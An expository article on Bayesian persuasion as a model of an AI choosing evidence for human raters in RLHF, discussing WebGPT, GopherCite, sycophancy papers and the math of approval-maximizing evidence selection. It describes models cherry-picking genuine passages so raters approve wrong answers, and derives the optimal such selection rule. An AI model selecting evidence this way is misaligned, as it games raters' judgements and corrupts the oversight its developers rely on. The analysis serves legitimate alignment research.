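# Bayesian persuasion models of an AI that chooses evidence for a human rater

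## What does it mean to model an AI's choice of evidence as persuasion?

Bayesian persuasion is an economic theory of how an informed party, the sender, can influence a decision-maker when he cannot pay or threaten her and can only choose what she gets to see. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced it in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and a judge who knows he chose it hoping for a conviction. In a later survey, Kamenica (2019) lists persuasion as one way to change what people do, alongside altering their incentives and making an outcome easier for them to reach.

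A similar situation arises when a language model answers a question and displays passages from its sources as support. A person rates the answer, usually after reading the passages but not the sources, and the developer trains the model on her rating. Even if every passage is genuine, the model picked it out of a much longer text, and training favours whatever picks earned good ratings. Modelling this as persuasion makes it possible to calculate how far the choice of genuine evidence can shift what a rater believes and what she approves.

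### Training on approval

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns each question into an answer with supporting passages. Raters judge only a sample of the policy's answers, because judging every one would be too slow and expensive. The developer therefore fits a second model, the reward model, to their past ratings and uses it to score the policy's answers during training.

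*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system in full. Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text browser, copy extracts from pages as references, and then write an answer from them. The model learned to use the browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, each with its own references, and the researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of these. Such a reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the difference is one point, the predicted probability is about 73 percent.

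The team used the scores in two ways. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that imitates the demonstrators. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates up to 64 answers, and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling worked better. Raters preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. Raters also made other annotations, but training used only their overall comparisons. The truth of an answer therefore affects its score only to the extent that raters notice it.

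Raters judge an answer's accuracy mostly by the references the AI provides. Nakano and colleagues argue that without references, a rater would have to do her own research, which is difficult and subjective, whereas she can judge fairly easily how well a set of extracts supports a claim. Raters also agree with each other more often on this narrower question. Using references is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves the rater dependent on evidence the AI chose.

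Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, showed the rater even less. Their DeepMind system, GopherCite, reads up to several thousand words of search results and supports its answer with a verbatim quotation from one document. A constraint on the output can guarantee that the quotation matches the source. Raters mark whether the answer is plausible and whether the quotation supports it. Under the instructions, an answer counts as supported only if the evidence is enough on its own to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. GopherCite writes the answer first and then produces a quotation based on that answer. Menick and colleagues note that nothing in the method ensures that the quotation reflects why the model made the claim.

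Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of a set of factual questions and 67 percent of a set of questions that ask for an explanation. These rates measure the raters' approval, which doesn't establish that the answers were true. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Menick and colleagues found that a supported claim can still be false, and that their models can select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Nakano and colleagues had already written that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumes. This is weak evidence, because the tendency could have come from the underlying GPT-3 without any training on approval.

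Both systems are built on models far weaker than current ones, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still describes existing alignment methods as dependent on human feedback. It uses the term "judge hacking" for when an AI system learns to exploit the prior beliefs and biases of the people who evaluate it.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

To put numbers on the rater's position, let μ be her prior, the probability she gives to the answer being correct before she sees any evidence. Her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. If a certain kind of passage accompanies correct answers with probability *a* and wrong answers with probability *b*, then on seeing such a passage she should believe that the answer is correct with probability

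μ*a* / (μ*a* + (1 − μ)*b*).

Suppose that 30 of every 100 answers are correct, and that the policy shows a quotation from a primary source with 80 percent of its correct answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Then 24 correct answers and 14 wrong ones carry such a quotation. A rater who sees one should put the chance of a correct answer at 24/38, or about 0.63. Of the 62 answers without a quotation only 6 are correct, so its absence should bring her down to about 0.10. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

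The rater's estimate changed because of the ratio of *a* to *b*. If the policy had found an equally good-looking quotation for every answer, right or wrong, the quotation would have been uninformative and her estimate would have stayed at 0.30. A passage's value as evidence therefore depends partly on its wording and partly on how often the policy would have produced something like it for a wrong answer, which the rater cannot learn from the passage itself.

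### Sender, receiver and signal structure

The probabilities *a* and *b* form a simple signal structure, which is the economists' term for a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor chooses a signal structure when he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, because each investigation has its own chance of producing incriminating findings when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. The parts correspond as follows.

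| In the theory | In the courtroom | In training on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Prosecutor | Policy |
| Receiver | Judge | Rater |
| State of the world | Defendant guilty or innocent | Answer correct or wrong |
| Signal structure | The investigation, with its chances of each finding | How often each kind of passage accompanies correct and wrong answers |
| Message | The reported finding | The passages on the rater's screen |
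| Action | Convict or acquit | Approve or reject |

The prosecutor gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, just as the policy's score rises with approval whether or not its answer is correct. This doesn't require the policy to have intentions, or even to represent whether its answer is right. A signal structure is a set of frequencies, which an outside observer could estimate by collecting many answers, checking them, and counting how often each passage accompanied correct and incorrect ones.

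The assumption of commitment carries over less well. In the theory, the sender fixes the signal structure in advance, the receiver knows it, and the sender cannot depart from it. In the courtroom example, the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of any investigation he runs. A policy has no such obligation, and it doesn't show the rater most of what it retrieved. The signal structure can include these omissions as part of the rule that connects answers to passages, but then the rater must know how the policy decides what to omit, which is a lot to assume.

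The running example uses the numbers from the courtroom. An answer is correct with probability 0.3, and the rater approves when her posterior is at least *t* = 0.5. The threshold *t* depends on her payoffs. If a right verdict is worth 1 to her and a wrong verdict 0, she should approve when the answer is at least as likely to be correct as wrong. If a wrong approval loses her three times what a right approval gains her, and a rejection gains and loses nothing, *t* rises to 0.75.

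If the AI always shows passages that reveal nothing, the rater's belief that an answer is correct stays at 0.3, and she rejects every answer. If it shows passages that always reveal the truth, she approves only the 30 percent of answers that are correct. Another policy can win more approvals than either of these, even from a rater who knows the policy.

The example simplifies the rater's work. WebGPT's raters chose between two answers instead of approving or rejecting a single one. GopherCite's "supported" label is closer to the model, because each rater answers yes or no depending on whether the quotation convinced her.

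### Three meanings of distortion

People who worry that selected evidence distorts a rater's judgement may have different complaints, and we can tell these apart using only the invented figures above.

If a rater knows the policy's habits and applies Bayes' rule, the probabilities she assigns average out to the true share of correct answers. For example, she gives a 0.63 probability of being correct to the 38 answers in 100 that come with a quotation and 0.10 to the other 62, which averages to the true share of 0.30. Economists call this requirement, that posteriors average to the prior, Bayes plausibility. A rater who is wrong about the policy's habits can violate it. If she thinks only 10 percent of wrong answers come with a quotation, when 20 percent do, she gives 0.77 to answers with a quotation and 0.09 to those without. Her average is then about 0.35, so she overrates the policy as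 a whole.

Two papers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, model users who make this kind of error. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), the chatbot draws its examples to fit the user's hypothesis, and she updates on them as if they were a fair sample, so she becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) first considers a user who believes the chatbot is impartial, although it chooses some of its responses to raise her belief in what she has already said as much as possible. Both users apply Bayes' rule correctly but are mistaken about how the chatbot selects its evidence.

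A well-informed rater can still be wrong about a particular answer. When a wrong answer comes with a quotation, she gives it a 63 percent chance of being correct. She would sometimes make this kind of mistake even with honestly gathered evidence, unless it amounted to proof. Across all answers with quotations, 63 percent are correct, so her estimate is accurate overall.

The last complaint concerns approvals. Of the 70 wrong answers in every 100, the rater approves the 14 that carry a quotation, so the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that she approves, is 20 percent. The share of her approvals that go to wrong answers is higher, at 14 in 38, or about 37 percent. The false approval rate is the figure that matters for training, because each false approval teaches the reward model to score a wrong answer well. This rate can be high even when the rater's beliefs are exactly right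 on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the general point that Bayes' rule fixes the average of the posteriors but not their spread, while an approval depends only on which side of the threshold a posterior falls.

The rater can approve some wrong answers and still do better with the evidence than without it. With no evidence, she would reject everything and judge 70 answers in 100 correctly. With the quotations, she judges 80 correctly, because she approves 24 correct answers and rejects 56 wrong ones. Whether she approves too many wrong answers depends on whether the comparison is with no evidence or with a full view of the source.

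### A young application

The theory was published in 2011, but its use for AI alignment is recent. An economist new to the field once asked on a discussion forum whether the model might help people learn from an AI that can also persuade them, and whether anyone had tried it. Someone replied that developers choose an AI's reward, so they can penalise it for withholding information, and that the harder problem would be making it truthful, which the theory assumes. Penalising omissions is harder than this reply suggests when the AI cites passages, because under RLHF a developer can penalise only what raters detect, and a rater who sees one quotation cannot see the paragraph that would have undercut it. The point about truthfulness is stronger, although enforcing verbatim quotation prevents the AI from inventing quotations, which leaves its selection of passages as the main concern.

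Some of the first papers reversed the roles. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) let a small language model persuade a large one in *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, which they believe is the first work to apply Bayesian persuasion to alignment. For each problem, they prepared seven pieces of information that stress different aspects of the solution. The small model, the Advisor, learned to send a signal that influences which piece the large model, the Receiver, gets to use. Its training rewarded signals that made the correct answer more likely. Across eleven Receivers, average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 43.5 percent with a piece drawn from the prior distribution, 47.6 percent with GPT-2 as Advisor, and 53.2 percent with the larger Phi-2. Bai and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 9.5 and 22.5 percent, which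 are about 4 and 10 percentage points.

On programming problems, a piece drawn from the prior lowered average accuracy from 30.6 to 28.6 percent, and GPT-2's signals then raised it to 32.5 percent, so part of the reported gain only makes up for that loss. The Advisor was rewarded for correct answers, so the experiment shows that well-chosen information can help a receiver but has little bearing on a sender rewarded for approval. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) likewise casts humans as senders, who would guide AI systems towards human values through what they tell those systems.

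Two later papers keep the human as the receiver. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user who consults several AI systems, each misaligned in its own way. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a single misaligned AI and a human who must guess a string of yes-or-no facts, where the AI gains from every "yes" she guesses. They prove that when the AI signals optimally for itself, the human's expected number of correct guesses is at most 1.5 times what she would get from her prior alone. If the facts are independent, the AI's signals don't increase her expected number of correct guesses.

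*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) deals most directly with selecting what a person sees. In it, an algorithm decides which features of a case to point out to human readers, some of whom are sophisticated about that choice and some naive. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) relaxes the theory in a different way by adding framing, which is wording that may change a receiver's beliefs in ways that Bayes' rule does not allow.

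*The Compliance Gap* (2026) is a preprint on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to do a task and then do not. It claims that RLHF is the mechanism that turns a model's text into a persuasion signal, which is the boldest claim of the group. In support, it points out that people are poor at judging from the text whether a system complied, while a record of the system's behaviour shows this almost perfectly. This pattern is consistent with the claim, but it would also appear without any persuasion if the text carried hardly any information about the behaviour.

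## How can selected evidence move a rater who knows it was selected?

A rater can know exactly how a policy selects its passages, apply Bayes' rule without error, and still approve twice as many answers as are correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved the equivalent result in their example of a prosecutor persuading a judge. Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so evidence that raises the rater's belief just to her threshold gets an answer approved just as proof would, and the policy can present evidence of that strength for many more answers than it can prove.

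### The model step by step

The sender and the receiver start from the same prior. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the order of events:

1. The sender chooses a signal structure.
2. The receiver learns which one he chose.
3. Chance settles the state of the world, with the probabilities in the prior.
4. The signal structure produces a message for that state.
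5. The receiver sees the message and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.
6. She takes the action that is best for her at her posterior.

Because of the second step, the rater can never mistake selected evidence for a random sample. She also knows what fraction of the policy's answers is correct, because the prior is shared.

The model also assumes that the sender reports the message honestly. Training for persuasion can break this assumption. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for convincing a simulated juror from a fixed set of evidence, and fabrications per trial rose more than fourfold.

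A last convention is that if two actions are equally good for the receiver, she takes the one the sender prefers. This matters little, because if she broke ties against the sender, he could make his evidence very slightly stronger and lose almost nothing.

### The prosecutor's best investigation

Suppose that 100 defendants come before the judge, that 30 of them are guilty, and that she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7, so it incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows these rates, so after an incriminating result she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. She convicts 60 percent of defendants although she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

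The same numbers apply to the rater. The policy shows supporting evidence with every correct answer and with 3/7 of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 60 come with support, and 30 of those are correct. The rater approves all 60 and rejects the other 40, all of which are wrong.

The table compares this with the other ways of showing evidence discussed so far, including the invented example in which a quotation accompanied 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones.

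| What the policy shows | Answers approved, of 100 | Wrong answers approved, of 70 | Verdicts that are right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The whole truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Quotations, 80 and 20 percent | 38 | 14 | 80 |
| Support for all correct and 3/7 of wrong answers | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Under the best policy for winning approval, the rater gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she rejected every answer unread. The evidence is informative, since it rules out 40 wrong answers with certainty, but it doesn't improve her accuracy. For each correct answer it leads her to approve, it also leads her to approve a wrong one.

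The persuasion here depends on her knowing how the evidence was selected, so that knowledge does not protect her. Support persuades her only because she knows that 40 wrong answers come without it. If the policy added support to those answers too, she would go back to rejecting everything. Similarly, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who makes some customers more willing to buy by frankly telling others that a car is wrong for them.

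Kamenica gives another example, from a model of traffic policing by the economist Edward Lazear. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 patrols can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and that drivers slow down wherever the chance of a patrol is at least 50 percent. If the police choose their miles at random, the chance is 30 percent everywhere and nobody slows down. If they always watch the same 30 miles, drivers slow down only on those miles. But if the police announce a 60-mile stretch and patrol a random half of it each day, drivers slow down on all 60 miles. The drivers know the rule and respond to it correctly, but the police still slow traffic on twice as many miles as they patrol, because they reveal only part of what they know.

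### Why no other selection wins more approvals

Let *a* be the probability that the policy shows support when the answer is correct, and *b* the probability that it does so when the answer is wrong. After seeing support, the rater approves if correct answers make up at least half of the supported ones:

0.3*a* ≥ 0.7*b*.

She approves a share 0.3*a* + 0.7*b* of the answers. Since 0.7*b* is at most 0.3*a*, this share is at most 0.6*a*, and since *a* is at most 1, the share is at most 0.6. The policy reaches 0.6 only if *a* = 1 and 0.7*b* = 0.3, which gives *b* = 3/7.

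More kinds of message would not help the policy. Suppose it used ten kinds of passage, and four of them led to approval. It could replace those four with a single message meaning "approve". The rater's posterior after that message would be an average of four posteriors, each at least 0.5, so she would still approve. Kamenica and Gentzkow use this argument to show that a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions.

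In the quotation example, the policy earns 38 approvals, and a rater who sees a quotation puts the probability that the answer is correct at 0.63. If the policy also finds quotations for the six correct answers that lacked one, approvals rise to 44 and that probability rises to 0.68. Withholding support from a correct answer therefore never helps the policy. Because 0.68 is higher than the rater requires for approval, the policy can also add quotations to 16 more wrong answers before the rater would stop approving, which brings the total to 60 approvals.

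These two adjustments explain the main features of the solution. When the rater rejects, she is certain that the answer is wrong, because every correct answer comes with support. When she approves, she is indifferent between approving and rejecting, because the policy supports as many wrong answers as it can while still getting her approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features hold more generally. Whenever the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. Under a mild technical condition, whenever the sender gains from persuasion and the receiver can't rule out any state, she is indifferent between two actions.

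### Bayes plausibility is the only limit

The solution is easier to generalise if we describe it by the beliefs it produces. The best policy leaves the rater with a posterior of 0.5 for 60 percent of answers and 0 for the other 40 percent. These average to the prior of 0.3, as Bayes plausibility requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the converse also holds, so any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some signal structure.

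Let message *s* appear with probability *a*ₛ when the answer is correct and *b*ₛ when it is wrong. Its overall frequency is

*w*ₛ = μ*a*ₛ + (1 − μ)*b*ₛ,

and by Bayes' rule the posterior after it is *p*ₛ = μ*a*ₛ / *w*ₛ. Hence *w*ₛ*p*ₛ = μ*a*ₛ. The probabilities *a*ₛ add up to 1 over all messages, so the products *w*ₛ*p*ₛ add up to μ. The average posterior equals the prior.

For the other direction, take any posteriors *p*ₛ and any frequencies *w*ₛ that add up to 1 and make the average posterior equal μ. Define

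*a*ₛ = *w*ₛ*p*ₛ / μ and *b*ₛ = *w*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) / (1 − μ).

The *a*ₛ and *b*ₛ are never negative, the *a*ₛ add up to μ/μ = 1, and the *b*ₛ add up to (1 − μ)/(1 − μ) = 1, so they form a proper signal structure. The overall frequency of message *s* is *w*ₛ*p*ₛ + *w*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) = *w*ₛ, and the posterior after it is *w*ₛ*p*ₛ / *w*ₛ = *p*ₛ, as intended.

The formulas can also be used to work out how to select evidence to produce a desired set of beliefs. To leave the rater with a belief of 0.5 for 60 percent of answers and 0 for the rest, the policy must show support with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1 when the answer is correct and 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7 when it is wrong.

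Under Bayes' rule, a policy cannot raise an informed rater's belief in every answer, because each increase needs a matching decrease elsewhere. But the policy can gain more from the increases than it loses from the decreases. The rater would reject every answer at her initial belief of 0.3, so the policy loses nothing when her belief in 40 of them falls to 0, and it gains an approval each time her belief rises to 0.5.

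### Reading the best policy off a graph

For a policy that scores 1 for each approval, the sender's expected payoff is a step function of the receiver's posterior. The payoff is 0 when the posterior is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

When evidence can lead to two posteriors, one below the prior and one above it, Bayes plausibility fixes how often each must occur. The sender's average payoff is then the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the corresponding points on the graph. Full disclosure uses posteriors of 0 and 1, so its line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and has height 0.3 at the prior of 0.3. The line for the quotation example joins the points at posteriors of about 0.10 and 0.63 and has height 0.38 at the prior. The highest line available runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and has height 0.6 there.

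If we do this for every possible prior, the greatest heights form a new curve, called the concave closure of the payoff. It is the lowest curve that never dips below the payoff graph and never bends upwards. For the step, its height is 2μ for any prior μ up to 0.5, and 1 for any higher prior.

The height of the concave closure at the prior is the largest approval rate that any signal structure can achieve. The ends of the closure's straight stretch, at 0 and 0.5, are the posteriors that the best policy produces. The prior of 0.3 lies three-fifths of the way from 0 to 0.5, so the higher posterior must occur 60 percent of the time, and the formulas above then give the signal structure. The sender gains from persuasion only at priors where the closure lies above the payoff graph.

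They coincide at both posteriors that the best policy produces, so the sender has no reason to add evidence once he has seen the result. No further evidence can win approval for an answer that the rater knows to be wrong. An answer at 0.5 already has her approval, and further evidence could only risk losing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for optimal signals in general.

The method is older than the theory of persuasion. Kamenica recounts that the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of game theorists between 1966 and 1968. One worry was that American negotiating tactics might reveal to the Soviet side what weapons the United States had. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the method to study how far an informed player should act on what he knows when his actions reveal it. The method can be drawn only when there are two or three states, because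 more states require too many dimensions.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) apply the theory to language models. They measure a sender's potential gain as the gap between the concave closure and the payoff without evidence. In the running example, this gap is 0.6. They then train small models with a reward based on how far the receiver's action raises the sender's payoff above the payoff without evidence. The trained models became much more persuasive, but the receiver during training is another language model, which sees the message and the prior but not the rule that produced the message. The gains therefore do not show that persuasion works on a receiver who knows how the sender selects evidence.

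### When the sender reveals everything or nothing

How much the sender reveals depends on the shape of the payoff graph. If the graph is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, every line between two of its points lies above it. Spreading the posteriors apart then always raises the sender's expected payoff, so the sender does best by spreading them all the way to 0 and 1, which is full disclosure. If the graph is concave, every such line lies below it, and the sender does best by revealing nothing.

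Suppose the rater reports her posterior as a score instead of approving or rejecting, and the policy's reward depends on that score. If the reward equals the score, the average reward is 0.30 whatever the policy shows, because posteriors average to the prior of 0.30. If the reward is the square of the score, the average is 0.09 when the policy shows nothing and 0.30 when it reveals everything. If the reward is the square root, those averages are about 0.55 and 0.30. A reward equal to the score therefore gives the policy no incentive either to distort the evidence or to inform the rater.

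Kamenica and Gentzkow work through a similar case with a lobbyist and a politician. The politician chooses a policy on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants to match the best one, ω. The lobbyist wants αω + (1 − α)ω*, a mixture of the best policy and a fixed target ω* that lies above 1. Apart from terms that no study can change, the lobbyist's expected payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate of ω. However extreme ω* is, he funds a fully revealing study if α is above one half, because this payoff is then convex in the estimate, and no study if α is below one half, because it is then concave.

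In this model the lobbyist never funds a slanted study, although industry-funded research often favours the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because real audiences are not fully rational, lobbyists distort results afterwards, or the payoffs differ from those in the example. The payoffs would differ, for instance, if the decision were yes-or-no.

An approval threshold makes the graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief neither convex nor concave, and the sender does best by revealing only part of the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender is sure to gain from persuasion under two general conditions. First, there must be some belief that the sender, if he held it, would want to share with the receiver. Second, the receiver must strictly prefer her current action, so that a small change in her belief would not alter it. Both conditions hold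 for a rater who rejects by default. When the receiver has finitely many actions, the second condition holds for almost every prior. As her choices become more finely graded, however, the sender's gain can become arbitrarily small.

The approving rater's exact indifference also depends on the policy being fitted to a known threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The highest line from (0, 0) now meets the payoff graph at 0.6, so the best policy satisfies even the strictest rater. It shows support for 20 wrong answers instead of 30 and gets 50 approvals in 100. Most raters who approve would then be more confident than their threshold requires.

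Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, study the general link between the curvature of a sender's payoff and disclosure. With two states, a sender whose payoff becomes more convex, in a broad sense that they define, chooses evidence at least as informative as before, whatever the prior. With more than two states, this holds for every prior only if the original payoff meets a demanding further condition. An answer that can be partly right, or right for the wrong reasons, involves more than two states, so the two-state result may not hold for it.

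### Closer alignment can mean less information

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a sender may tell a receiver less, rather than more, as their interests come closer together. The sender can persuade a receiver with weaker evidence if she is already inclined to do what he wants.

In the running example, the policy gains from every approval, so a rater who becomes more lenient, approving at 0.4 instead of 0.5, moves closer to the policy's interests. The policy can now show support for 45 wrong answers along with the 30 correct ones, because 30/75 is 0.4. Approvals rise from 60 to 75, and support becomes less informative to the rater. She can identify only 25 wrong answers for certain, down from 40.

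Aligning the policy's incentives more closely with the rater's, by contrast, changes its behaviour only past a threshold. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of ρ to the policy's score whenever the rater's verdict is right. A wrong answer with support then earns 1 for the approval, and a wrong answer without support earns ρ for the correct rejection. As long as ρ is below 1, the policy still does best by showing support for 3/7 of the wrong answers, as before. Once ρ exceeds 1, it does best by revealing everything. But to add the bonus, the developer would have to know which verdicts were right, and developers usually ask a rater because nobody knows this yet.

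Curello and Sinander's results imply that a bonus equal to a fixed multiple of the receiver's payoff always makes the sender's payoff more convex in their sense, so with two states it never leads to less informative evidence. The guarantee can fail if the sender values each further gain to the receiver less than the one before. The effect of closer alignment on disclosure depends on whose preferences change and how.

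### Real passages allow fewer signal structures

The theorem lets the sender use any signal structure, but a policy that may only quote genuine passages has fewer options.

The AI may be unable to find out whether its answer is correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by redefining the state as the result of the most informative investigation the sender could carry out. Suppose the most thorough search possible would sort the 100 answers into 25 that are each correct with probability 0.9 and 75 that are each correct with probability 0.1. The rater's posterior must then stay between 0.1 and 0.9. The highest line runs from (0.1, 0) to (0.5, 1) and has height 0.5 at the prior. The AI achieves this by showing support for all 25 strong answers and 25 of the weak ones. It gets 50 approvals instead of 60, and the rater can no longer be certain when she rejects, because 5 of the 50 rejected answers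 are correct.

The sources may also lack a convincing passage for some answers. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) models a sender who commits to a rule but can send only the evidence that exists in each state. He may withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose that a convincing genuine passage exists for every correct answer but for only 20 percent of the wrong ones, and that the policy has no evidence for the rest. It can then win approval for at most the 30 correct answers and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, or 44 in total. A supported answer is correct with probability 0.68, so the rater is no longer indifferent, and 86 of her 100 verdicts are right. How much selection can achieve here depends on how often the sources contain a passage that makes a wrong answer look right.

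Restrictions of this kind can also make the best selection hard to find. Hoefer and colleagues prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can guarantee the sender even a modest fraction of the best possible result when there are many states. The problem is easy in some special cases, such as when one message, like silence, is available in every state. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so ordinary collections of passages may not be difficult. Still, it is a reason to treat the optimum as an upper limit on what training will find rather than a prediction of it.

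Economists have modeled such limits in several ways. *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (2023) allows the sender only some of the sets of posteriors that Bayes plausibility permits. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) imposes external limits on how informative the sender's evidence can be, and notes that the standard framework usually treats every experiment as feasible. On the graph, a restricted sender has fewer lines to choose from, so he can at best match the concave closure.

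Noise in communication can make persuasion impossible. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) studies a channel that sometimes turns one message into the other, and finds cases in which the receiver never becomes confident enough to act. In the running example, suppose the rater mistakes support for its absence, or the reverse, with probability ε, and knows this. Even if the policy reveals everything, apparent support brings her belief to at least 0.5 only when 0.3(1 − ε) ≥ 0.7ε, that is, when ε ≤ 0.3. If she misreads more often than that, no selection of passages will win her approval.

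*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) comes closer to how a policy chooses among the passages it has retrieved. In that model, the sender has a collection of anecdotes and sends one to the receiver. As his preferences move away from hers, he picks more extreme anecdotes, until he always sends the most extreme one he has. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so the slant does not bias her beliefs on average. But she usually learns less, because the most extreme anecdote tends to vary more from one collection to the next than a typical one does. How much information she loses depends on how the anecdotes are distributed.

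## How far can a Bayesian rater be misled, and how does her prior limit it?

If the rater's prior μ is below her approval threshold *t*, she will approve at most a share μ/*t* of the answers, however many passages the policy shows her and whatever rule it uses to choose them. This assumes that her prior is correct and that she knows the rule. In the running example, the limit is 60 approvals in 100, which the policy reaches.

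### The bound on approvals

Let *A* be the share of answers that the rater approves. Her posterior is at least *t* for each of these, and it is at least 0 for the rest, so her average posterior is at least *At*. Bayes plausibility requires this average to equal μ. Therefore *At* ≤ μ, and

*A* ≤ μ/*t*.

This is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large, given its average. The policy reaches the limit only if her belief is exactly *t* after every approved answer and 0 after every rejected one. Her beliefs must average to her prior, so any belief above these levels reduces how often the policy can win approval.

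A similar argument limits the false approval rate. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of correct and of wrong answers that she approves. At least a share *t* of her approvals must go to correct answers, so

μ*a* ≥ *t*(μ*a* + (1 − μ)*b*).

Solving for *b*, and using the fact that *a* is at most 1, gives

*b* ≤ μ(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − μ)).

The right-hand side is the prior odds, μ/(1 − μ), divided by the odds at the threshold, *t*/(1 − *t*). The policy that wins the most approvals also reaches this second limit, by showing support for every correct answer and for this share of the wrong ones.

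Each cell in the table gives the largest share of all answers that the rater can be led to approve, followed by the matching false approval rate.

| Prior μ | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.7 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20%, 11.1% | 14.3%, 4.8% | 11.1%, 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 60%, 42.9% | 42.9%, 18.4% | 33.3%, 4.8% |
| 0.45 | 90%, 81.8% | 64.3%, 35.1% | 50%, 9.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the threshold odds by nine, so it cuts the false approval rate to a ninth of its earlier value, whatever the prior. Total approvals fall too, but only to five ninths, because the policy still supports every correct answer. A strict rater therefore loses nothing here, but only because the policy can make the evidence for a correct answer as strong as she requires. In the earlier example, even the most thorough search leaves a 10 percent doubt, so a rater with a threshold above 0.9 would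 reject everything.

If a rater approves an answer only when she thinks its probability of being right is at least *t*, then at most a share 1 − *t* of her approvals can go to wrong answers, whatever her prior. With a threshold of 0.9, at most one approval in ten is a mistake. Many wrong answers may still get through, because that number also depends on her prior and on how many wrong answers there are.

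### What selection cannot do to a well-informed rater

Bayes plausibility rules out a bias in her average belief. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, consider correct and wrong answers separately. They prove that if an answer is correct, her posterior probability that it is correct, averaged over the passages the policy might show with a correct answer, is at least as high as her prior. If the answer is wrong, the corresponding average is at most her prior. They trace the result to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited it to Turing.

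With two states the proof is short. Message *s* appears with overall frequency *w*ₛ and gives her a posterior of *p*ₛ, so among correct answers it appears with frequency *w*ₛ*p*ₛ/μ. Her average posterior for correct answers is therefore 1/μ times the sum of *w*ₛ*p*ₛ². Because her posteriors average to μ overall, that sum equals μ² plus their variance. Her average posterior for correct answers is then μ plus the variance divided by μ, which is at least μ. For wrong answers, the same steps give μ minus the variance divided by 1 − μ.

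In the running example, the variance is 0.06. Her average belief that the answer is correct rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when it is correct and falls to about 0.21 when it is wrong. The policy that gets the most approvals therefore moves her belief, on average, towards the truth in both cases.

A rater's belief in the truth can rise on average even when most observations lower it. In an example from Francetich and Kreps, Alice puts a probability of 0.1 on a die being loaded so that it shows five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. If the die is loaded, a single throw has a 4/5 chance of showing another face and lowering her belief that it is loaded to about 0.096. A five raises it to about 0.118, so her average belief after one throw is just above 0.1.

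A policy can move a rater's belief away from the truth on most wrong answers, even while moving it closer to the truth on average across them. If her prior that an answer is correct is 0.45 and her threshold is 0.5, the policy can show support for 82 percent of wrong answers, raising her belief to 0.5 each time. Her belief falls to 0 for the other 18 percent, so her average belief for wrong answers is about 0.41, which is below her prior.

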